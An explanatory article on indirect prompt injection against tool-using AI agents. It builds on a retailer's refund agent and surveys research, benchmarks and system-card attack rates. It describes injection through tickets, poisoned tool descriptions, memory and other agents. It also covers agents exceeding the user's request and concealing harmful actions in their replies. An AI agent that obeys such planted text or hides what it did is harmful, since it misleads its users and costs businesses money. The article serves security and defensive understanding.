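# Prompt injection through tool results, and the risks of giving AI agents write access to business data

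## How a tool-using agent works and whose permissions it uses

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text diverts the model from the task its user or owner set. When a model can only write answers, the damage is usually limited to a bad answer. But businesses now connect AI agents to systems where they can also search customer databases, send email and move money. A stranger who can email the company or fill in a form on its website can then supply text to software that has the company's own access rights.

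The word "agent" had many meanings until recently. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He settled on this definition after crowdsourcing 211 others. A tool here is a function that ordinary software makes available to the model. For example, an online retailer might give an agent part of its customer-support work, with five tools: read ticket, search customers, update customer record, send email and issue refund.

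### One pass through the loop

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, and a support worker asks the agent to deal with the ticket. The retailer's program sends the model the company's standing instructions, the worker's request and a description of each tool that gives its name, purpose and arguments. All the text the model processes at once is called its context.

The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the read-ticket tool and gives the ticket's number. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model only emits the request and ordinary code runs it. That code takes the arguments, attaches credentials that the retailer stored when it set up the agent, and queries the ticket system. The query returns the tool result, in this case the customer's message. The program adds it to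 the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. In Anthropic's interface, the result is placed in a message that has the user's role.

The model then outputs its next call, perhaps to search for the customer by the sender's address. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The kettle ticket might take five rounds: read the ticket, find the customer, refund the order, note the refund on the record, and email an apology.

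A tool call consists of a tool name and some arguments, and it doesn't record which sentence in the context led to it. The refund code receives the same request whether the support worker's instruction or a line in the customer's message prompted it, and it attaches the same credentials in both cases.

Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before the retailer receives a response. The retailer can see afterwards what ran, but its own code usually cannot inspect a search result before the model continues from it.

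### Connectors, MCP and tenants

Companies rarely write every tool themselves. A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and a business system such as a mailbox, a file store or a ticket tracker. Some connectors can only read data, while others have write access, which is permission to create, change, delete or send something. Anthropic advises companies to have whoever owns the data risk approve write access separately. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same kind of link, called an "app", which retrieves information from services like Gmail and SharePoint and writes back to them.

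Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools on outside servers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, according to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, though download counts measure use only loosely because they include a lot of automated rebuilding. The software firm Honeycomb said in the same announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, which may be a better indication of use.

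Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs. It holds the conversation, coordinates the model and enforces the rules on consent. Each server provides tools for using a business system, and the host creates a separate client to communicate with each server. A server lists its tools on request. When the model calls a tool, the client forwards the call to the server, which returns a result that can contain text, images, audio, links or whole embedded documents.

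Under this design, a server should not be able to read the full conversation or see into other servers. This prevents a badly written shipping connector from browsing the retailer's tickets through the protocol. But the separation ends inside the model's context, because the host's job includes gathering context from all the clients. A stranger's message from the ticket server therefore ends up in the same context as the refund tool from the payment server.

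Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that applications "should" always let a person deny a tool call, but it does not require this, and it leaves the form of interaction to whoever builds the application. So the retailer and its software vendor decide whether a refund waits at an approval gate, where a person has to confirm it.

The business systems behind the connectors are mostly cloud services that many companies share. Each company has its own tenant, a separate area with its own data, users and settings. This separation keeps one retailer's staff and software out of another's records, but it does not stop outsiders from sending text into a tenant through ordinary channels. A stranger's complaint, for example, enters the retailer's tenant as soon as the support mailbox accepts it.

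### Delegated access and service accounts

Every tool call needs authorization. Microsoft's identity platform, which controls access to business customers' email, calendars and files, gives applications two ways to get it. With delegated access, the application acts for a signed-in user and can access only what that user can. With app-only access, it acts under its own identity, commonly called a service account, with no user present.

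Delegated and app-only permissions can differ greatly in reach, even when they share a name. In Microsoft's example, an application with the delegated version of Files.Read.All can read the files that its user can open, while one with the app-only version can read every file in the tenant. An administrator generally has to approve the app-only version, but this safeguard depends on the administrator noticing which version the application is requesting.

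Anthropic's connectors use delegated access by default. An owner makes the connector available to the organization and to particular groups, each member links their own account, and Claude inherits that member's permissions in the connected service. Some products mix the arrangements. In Anthropic's Slack integration, a personal connector can reach only what the person asking can reach, while a connector that an administrator attached to the channel may open documents that person cannot. All these checks depend on people and systems, not on what the agent later reads, and the organization settles most of them before the agent starts work.

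Suppose the retailer runs its support agent on a service account because tickets also arrive at night. The agent can read and edit every customer record, email any address and refund any order, all without approval. Each human support worker can see only the customers in one region and needs a manager's approval for refunds above $200. Those limits would also apply to the agent under delegated access, but they don't apply to the service account unless the retailer adds them.

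Delegated access can be broader than a service account's access. An agent that works for the head of finance inherits all of that person's permissions, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one task, while an administrator could give a service account far fewer. Either arrangement can violate least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs.

### The confused deputy

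Computer security called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case, with inessential details changed, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

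The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used its own authority to open the file the customer named. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own license and the customer's, with no way to keep them apart. Among the obvious fixes, banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and adding conditions for opening a file led to a rule with fourteen logical operators. Hardy's solution was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

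The support agent is in much the same position. The person who writes a ticket has no right to issue refunds, but the agent does. If the payment system checks only whether the agent's account may issue refunds, the check will correctly pass every time. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's term to AI agents and recommends capabilities as the remedy. However, agents are somewhat harder to secure this way than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler received the file name in a known slot that only the customer filled, so a designer could tie the customer's authority to that slot. In an agent's context, the worker's request and the customer's complaint are both text, and both can influence a single tool call.

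Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy" for a narrower fault, in which a user consents to an intermediary server once and an attacker's program later exploits that consent to get access as the user. Developers can fix this by recording consent separately for each client program. The guidance also forbids servers to accept access tokens that weren't issued for them. These rules establish that a credential is genuine and that the right program holds it. They don't stop an agent from acting on a stranger's instruction, because the agent is the right program and its credential is genuine.

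### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2022) gave prompt injection its widely used name in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, applying it to examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, the same month that Jonathan Cefalu of the firm Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". Goodside's prompts contained a fixed instruction to translate into French, followed by the text to translate. When that text contained an instruction of its own, GPT-3 followed it instead of translating.

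Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which a program pastes a user's input into a database query and the input contains commands. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the input separately, so that the database treats the input only as data. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he judged it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures because of how a model processes its context.

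Goodside's case is direct injection, in which the attacker types hostile text into the application and that text overrides the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which the user is innocent and the application retrieves the hostile text from another source. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and against their own test applications. The text could be in an email, a code repository, a document in a private collection or a web page, even if human visitors to the page would not see it. Greshake and colleagues also anticipated the risk to businesses, describing an assistant that reads an email containing instructions and follows them by looking up personal data and sending messages.

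Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on whom the agent is working for. A customer who types a hostile instruction into the retailer's chat window is the agent's user, so the injection is direct. If the same customer puts it in a ticket and a support worker asks the agent to handle the ticket, the injection is indirect and the worker is one of its victims.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop the restrictions its maker placed on it, for example by wrapping a forbidden question in a fictional scenario. The person doing it usually wants the output for themselves. An indirect prompt injection may borrow jailbreaking techniques, but it need not ask for anything forbidden. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built their test scenarios around actions close to the agent's normal work. In one, the attacker tries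 to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. Marking an email as read doesn't break any content rule, and issuing a refund doesn't either, so a model that reliably refuses dangerous questions may still issue a refund that it should not.

### Who can write into what the support agent reads

Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered. The support agent reads a lot of it.

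| Tool | What it does | Who can write the text that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Returns the message, earlier replies and attachments | Anyone who has the support address or finds the web form; anyone whose email the sender forwards; staff, in internal notes |
| Search customers | Returns matching customer records | Customers, who enter their own names, addresses and delivery notes; staff; other software that imports records; the agent itself |
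| Update customer record | Changes fields in a record | The database, which confirms the change and may repeat the saved text |
| Send email | Sends a message to any address | The retailer's mail service; the recipient, whose reply arrives as a new ticket |
| Issue refund | Returns money for an order | The payment provider, which confirms or declines |

Customer records are easier than tickets to mistake for trusted internal data, because they sit in the retailer's own database. A search on a common surname may return a dozen records, and whatever those customers typed into the delivery notes then enters the agent's context while it handles someone else's complaint. An attacker may not need to control much text, either. Dziemian and colleagues gave participants in their attack competition control over a fixed part of a single source, such as the message or review field in a tool result. However,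 they also showed participants the agent's conversation so far, which few outsiders would see in practice.

The update tool makes the distinctions in the table even less clear. When the agent copies part of a ticket into a customer's notes, it puts a stranger's words in a record that staff also write in. A later search returns the note without showing where the text came from, unless the retailer has stored its origin with it.

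## How text in a tool result becomes an unintended tool call

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle also wants a refund for a working espresso machine. Below the complaint, the customer adds a paragraph worded like an internal note from the retailer's staff, with the espresso machine's order number and a claim that this order is also due a refund. The support worker skims the ticket and asks the agent to deal with it.

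### From the ticket to the call

The read-ticket tool returns a record with several fields, including the sender's address and the message. So far the software has handled the planted paragraph correctly, as text in the message field that the ticket system would never run as a command. The retailer's program then adds the record to the conversation and formats it all as one long string, with markers that show where each part begins and whether its role is system, user, assistant or tool.

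Next, a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Only tokens, such as those for a quotation mark or a bracket, now show where the message field begins and ends. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which take different kinds of input through separate interfaces. An agent receives the worker's request and the customer's complaint in a single context, with only separators between them.

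The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. This process produces tool calls in the same way as any other output. The model may produce a refund call with the kettle's order number, and then a second one with the espresso machine's. The retailer's program runs both calls, and both payments go through because the orders exist and the agent's account is allowed to issue refunds.

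The paragraph also stays in the context after the agent reads it. In the five-round kettle ticket, it is present for four more tool calls and the final reply, so it may influence the email even if it fails to influence the refund. *AgentSys* (2026) identifies this persistence as a critical aspect of indirect injection.

### Why the model has no enforced boundary

The customer was able to cause the second refund because no part of a standard language model restricts it to following instructions from the worker's tokens. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces the lack of this restriction to the model's first step, which converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "refund" gets the same embedding whether the worker or the customer typed it. At each later layer, the state from which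 the model will compute its next token receives a weighted sum of contributions from earlier positions, including those of the customer's text. Training sets the rules for those weights, and they can't all be zero for the customer's text, because the agent needs that text to find out that the kettle is cracked.

Pant and colleagues derive a limit on how well anyone could recover a text's origin from the model's internal state. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

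½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of states. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical, so a distance of 0.9 would leave an error rate of 5%. For single embeddings some overlap is certain, as the word "refund" shows. For the deeper states, which also reflect a word's position and neighbors, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it. Their result is therefore best read as an argument that a standard model offers no guarantee. It gives no failure rate for any particular model.

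Role markers are supposed to supply the missing information. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's instructions outrank the user's and tool results are treated as information rather than instructions. However, a marker is another token in the sequence, and its effect depends on how the model learned to treat it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most current ways of separating instructions from data "best-effort heuristics".

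*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a role marker can have little effect on which role a model internally assigns to text. The researchers put identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on that state. They then took messages that real users had typed to chatbots, marked them as tool results, and gave them to four open-weight models. The probe still assigned a probability of 76–88% to the user role and never more than 20% to the tool role, so the models internally represented text that sounded like a user as user text despite its tool marker.

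An agent seems more likely to follow a command in a tool result when the command registers more strongly as user text. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarize web pages that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. They kept the command fixed and varied the wording around it over 1,000 attempts. The agent complied 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most strongly.

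Models carry some information about whether a piece of text is an instruction. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the same short commands, with the user asking the model either to carry out the command or to summarize it as a note. A probe told the two cases apart with an AUROC of about 0.92 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even after the researchers reversed the formatting cues between training and testing. In one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe could already read this signal in earlier layers, but altering it there never changed which tool the model chose. Altering it in certain later layers changed 82–98% of the choices.

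The two sets of findings are compatible. In Yu and colleagues' test, both versions were user messages that differed in the user's own framing, so models may pick up on framing more reliably than on markers. Neither group probed the largest commercial models, in which the signal could be stronger. But even a signal that a probe can read does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the customer's text.

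### The comparison with SQL injection

The fix for SQL injection that Willison hoped to match is the parameterized query. A program first sends the database a query with a blank in it, such as a search for customers with a surname to be supplied later. The database parses the query and determines which operation it will run before the program supplies the surname. If a customer has typed database commands into the surname field, the database searches for that text as a surname instead of running it.

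*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this method's success to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser distinguish code from data. Natural language has no equivalent, so a request to refund an order can have the same wording whether it is a worker's command or a line in a customer's message.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals assume the two attacks are alike. Database engines process instructions and data differently, so mitigations for SQL injection can enforce that distinction. He says a language model only predicts the next token, so developers who label or filter the data are overlaying a distinction that the model itself doesn't make. He therefore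 thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike Hardy's compiler, a confused deputy that a better design could repair. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and to use ordinary software rules to limit what the attacker could do with them. He also notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the technique was discovered, because so many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears that businesses are now repeating this with AI.

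The probes indicate that models do represent something like the difference between instructions and data, so the NCSC argument goes slightly too far in its account of models. But models don't enforce that difference, and the NCSC's practical advice depends only on this lack of enforcement. Developers can also put enforcement outside the model. Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem any system in which separate software decides whether to authorize a tool call. For example, if the refund software accepted only the order number that the worker had selected, the planted paragraph could not add the espresso machine. This would resemble a parameterized query, since trusted code would fix the operation and its target before the customer's text had any influence.

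The argument may also not go far enough. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The right action depends on whether that claim is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will also fail to process refunds that the department head did approve.

Parameterized queries keep a value from becoming a command, but they don't check that the value is accurate. In ordinary business software, a programmer has usually decided in advance which field counts as proof of approval, whereas an agent's model often has to determine this while it processes the text. So agents would probably remain easier to mislead than databases even if researchers found a way to fully separate instructions from data.

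### Four outcomes

The most visible outcome is a call to the wrong tool. If the worker asked only for a summary of the ticket, any refund is unintended and will appear in the log of tool calls. *CounterSteer* (2026) ranks this kind of hijack as the most severe, above cases where the agent uses a legitimate tool but puts the attacker's content in one of its arguments.

Wrong arguments may be harder to notice, though. Suppose the worker did ask for a refund, but the agent issues one for the espresso machine instead of the kettle. The refund will pass a check on whether a refund suits the task. Wang and colleagues make this point about defenses that verify only which action the agent is taking. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, but text planted in an existing review led it to post a one-star review.

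The planted text can change a tool call's argument without mentioning it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that an injection can alter how the model interprets the results of earlier calls. Wang and colleagues describe false facts that make an agent follow the wrong branch of a conditional instruction, and passages that disrupt a comparison such as finding the highest or lowest value. If the worker's instruction is to refund orders delivered in the last 30 days, a false delivery date in the ticket could be enough to trigger a refund that shouldn't be issued.

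An injection can also make the agent skip a step. The agent might refund the kettle but not add the note to the customer's record, so the next worker doesn't learn of the refund. In Dziemian and colleagues' email scenario, the attacker wanted the agent to leave the deadline message out of the user's summary as well as mark it as read. An omitted call leaves no entry in the log, so a reviewer can find it only by knowing what should have happened.

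Finally, the agent can give the user a false report. The model writes its closing reply from the same context as its tool calls, so the planted text can influence both. The attacker in the shopping example also wanted the assistant to tell the user that it had posted the five-star review. Dziemian and colleagues treated concealment as a central part of the threat. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a separate judge found that the agent's reply met certain criteria, which always included hiding that action. A support worker who reads that the agent has refunded the kettle and apologized has little reason to open the log, which lists the second refund.

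### Requests that fit the task

The espresso machine's refund is hard to catch partly because the agent was issuing a refund anyway. An instruction to export the whole customer database would look odd in a complaint about a kettle. To test detection when nothing looks odd, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed authority for the assistant to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, it made an ordinary request, such as asking the user to confirm a meeting. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, which is close to guessing. The emails had none of the typical phrases of an attack, and a classifier couldn't tell from them whether the user had really given permission.

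Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested Llama 3.3 70B as an email assistant on the emails. When the user asked only for a summary, the model still sent replies to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of the neutral ones. The false claim of authority apparently made little difference, since the model often went beyond the user's request without it.

Newer models had a related problem. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorized with an unauthorized request to write to someone outside the organization. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, although the colleagues' messages contained no false claims of authority. An explicit rule that outside messages needed the user's approval reduced these rates to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A ticket that mixes a genuine complaint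 with an unjustified request has the same structure.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a general argument that some of these cases have no good solution. Suppose two tickets have identical text saying that a manager has approved a second refund. The claim is true in one case, and the customer made it up in the other. An agent that can't check has to treat the two tickets alike. If it pays with probability *p*, it pays the fraudulent customer with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest one with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other. The proof does not show that such pairs always exist. The retailer's agent could tell the tickets apart by looking up the manager's approval in the retailer's own system, so the argument is mainly a reason to give agents reliable ways to check.

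An injection can be hard to recognize even when it is unrelated to the agent's task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors that screen what an agent's tools return, and finds that nearly all of them had the most trouble with requests for some unrelated but harmless task. One detector caught 93% of these, the next best caught 39%, and the others caught at most 20%. For injections related to the task, a detector called Sheltron caught 87%, while a general-purpose Qwen model acting as a judge caught 1%. The judge's instructions were not to flag ordinary requests between people, which may partly explain its poor result. Detectors seem to respond to particular signs of an attack, which both plausible and harmless requests can lack.

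### Other routes into the context

A planted passage can also reach the agent through a tool's description. The host program puts tool descriptions in the context before the agent reads any ticket, and whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools. Suppose the retailer installs a parcel-tracking connector from an outside developer. The developer could write a description that tells the agent to supply customer details that tracking a parcel doesn't require. The agent would take this instruction for a required step in using the tool. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for this attack, calls it tool poisoning, a name it takes from the security firm Invariant Labs.

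CrowdStrike's *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a tool that supposedly just adds two numbers. The tool's description leads the agent to read a private key from the user's computer and pass it to the tool in an extra argument. The theft happens when the agent fills in the arguments, so a review of the tool's code could miss it. CrowdStrike also warns of misleading usage examples and of input formats that accept more than they appear to, such as one with a field that gives a new user administrator rights.

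Poisoning a tool description is harder than emailing the support desk because the attacker has to control a server that the company connects to. But the poisoned text is then present for every ticket the agent handles. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, reports that this text can bias which tool the model picks while staying invisible to human reviewers. Invariant Labs' research also covers "tool shadowing", in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool, and "rug pulls", in which a server changes a description after the user has approved it. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that MCPTox built 1,348 malicious cases from 45 real servers. The 20 agent setups tested in MCPTox generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit.

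Injected text can also reach a later tool call through stored memory, because some agents save notes and load them back into the context in later sessions. If an agent reads in a ticket that a customer's refunds have prior approval and saves that as a note, the claim can return weeks later in the agent's own wording, without the ticket. Text saved in customer records can return in the same way. *CounterSteer* tracks cases where injected text leaks into a call the attacker was not targeting, but does not count them as compromises. Such leaks may deserve more weight when an agent writes to a shared database, because other agents and staff will read the record later.

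Memory can also help an agent resist requests that go beyond what the user delegated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that the rate at which models carried out such requests fell from 30% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 25% for GPT-5.4 after a history of legitimate requests. They caution that an attacker who shapes that history could instead lead the agent to treat more actions as permitted.

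Messages from other agents reach the context in the same way. A larger retailer might use one agent to sort tickets and another to issue refunds. If the sorting agent repeats the planted claim in its summary, the refund agent receives it from a source it is supposed to act on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that exchanges with third parties and the use of memory are "instructional by design", so a blanket rule against following instructions found there would break the system. They cite ConVerse, a test of conversations between agents, in which malicious requests inside plausible discussion led to privacy violations in up to 88% of cases.

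All of these routes end in one sequence of tokens, but attacks and defenses don't necessarily carry over between them. *MCPTox* reports that attack text designed for tool results succeeded far less often when it was moved into tool descriptions. Yu and colleagues found that changes to a model's internal state that reduced attacks through one channel transferred poorly to others. A company that has tested its agent only with hostile tickets therefore knows little about how the agent will handle a hostile tool description or a false memory.

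## How often current models follow injected instructions

A model may ignore an injected instruction in a ticket. Some testers measure the attack success rate as the share of individual attempts that work. Others use the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a set number of attempts works, which gives a higher figure. The choice of attacker can affect the rate even more than the choice of measure. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, published rates for a single attempt range from 0.2% to 91%.

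### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The competition had a $40,000 prize pool, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

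Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 coding agents and eight agents that operate a computer through its screen. The published rates cover 37 scenarios because the researchers left out the results of an opening round of four. In each scenario, a participant wrote text into a marked part of a tool result, file or web page and then watched what the agent did. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants would not all target one with a reputation for weakness.

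Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13, about a third.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, like the retailer's support agent, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. The researchers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, and they suspect these resembled the models' safety training more than the other scenarios did.

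More capable models were not necessarily better at resisting attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the competition, the correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

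The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, but no attack that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who can beat the strongest model can probably beat most of the others with the same text.

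### What counted as a success

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked for the harmful action, and a language model called the prompt judge assessed the agent's reply. The prompt judge read the conversation without the attacker's text and scored the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment. Every score had to exceed 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the prompt judge.

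The published rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because of the concealment requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the prompt judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 satisfied the prompt judge only 24% of the time after a harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is more relevant for a retailer worried about refunds, because an unjustified refund costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it, although staff can react sooner if it does.

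The rates also depend on how the researchers counted attempts. They counted every try against a model, including the many that participants made while experimenting and never submitted for judging. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. An equally skilled group that experimented less before submitting would have had a higher success rate per attempt.

### How far the rates are an upper bound

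Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could see the conversation, and they knew which tools the agent had used so far and which tool call they had to cause, including its arguments. Someone who emails the retailer's support desk knows none of this and would have to guess what the worker will ask the agent to do. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off the filters that some of them run around their models.

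However, this argument concerns what attackers know and can access, and a more skilled attacker can do much better with the same access. OpenAI ran GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on an internal copy of the competition's environment. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The competition's rates are therefore better read as what several hundred people achieved in three weeks than as an upper limit.

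Two other features of the competition could have affected the rates. Each attack had only one turn to work, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to an agent's replies. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning turned off. When the researchers reran the successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% worked with it, so reasoning may help somewhat, but they tested this on only one model.

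### Scores for newer models

Gray Swan has since held more competitions and turned the attacks that worked on many models into a benchmark, a fixed set that developers can run against new models. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety and capability documents that accompany new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results on 1,810 of these attacks. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, averaged across scenarios, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published the same week, covers 1,804 attacks. The success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Among other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most had rates between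 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in scenarios where it operated a screen, with a rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, the setting closest to the retailer's support agent. In the competition, by contrast, tool use was the easiest setting to attack. But the benchmark's attacks were aimed at other models, so the retailer can't infer from the 0.0% how Fable 5.1 would do against an attacker targeting it specifically.

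OpenAI also tests its models against indirect attacks that GPT-Red generates. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to resist 3.77% of these attacks and Astra failed to resist 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. Astra's training also used GPT-Red, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that attacker. On Gray Swan's human-written attacks, the improvement was about threefold. This is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker, although the two tests count attempts differently.

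Direct injection appears closer to solved than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red generated. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times as high. A low published failure rate for attacks typed into a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent that reads tickets will resist instructions injected into them.

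A model's failure rate can vary widely between tests. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task can't reach the internet but can reach a simulated message board, where messages encourage it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed 3.77% of the time in a different test of planted instructions, followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to bring out such behavior, so 52% isn't typical of ordinary use.

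### Why scores from different tests don't compare

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported results on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios from Gray Swan's benchmark, with a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The September card added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rates for Opus 5 rose to 0.4% and 4.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card. Fable 5's rate on the September attacks was 6.5%, compared with Opus 5's 4.8%. Comparing it with Opus 5's July rate instead would make Fable 5 seem more than three times as easy to attack.

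The published rate is an average across scenarios, so the mix of scenarios alone can change it. Fable 5.1 failed far more often in scenarios that involved screens than in others. If half of the scenarios had involved screens, its rate would have been about 2% instead of 1.0%.

Competition participants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models released later. Anthropic therefore now reports benchmark scores only for models that were not in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in it faces attacks written for other models.

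Testers also enable different protections. Anthropic ran its models without the filters it has built against prompt injection but with its standard classifiers, which block certain dangerous requests. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may have included extra protection. OpenAI's 8.5% is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The two September sets are nearly the same size and come from the same two competition periods, so the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra is probably real, although the exact ratio between them means little.

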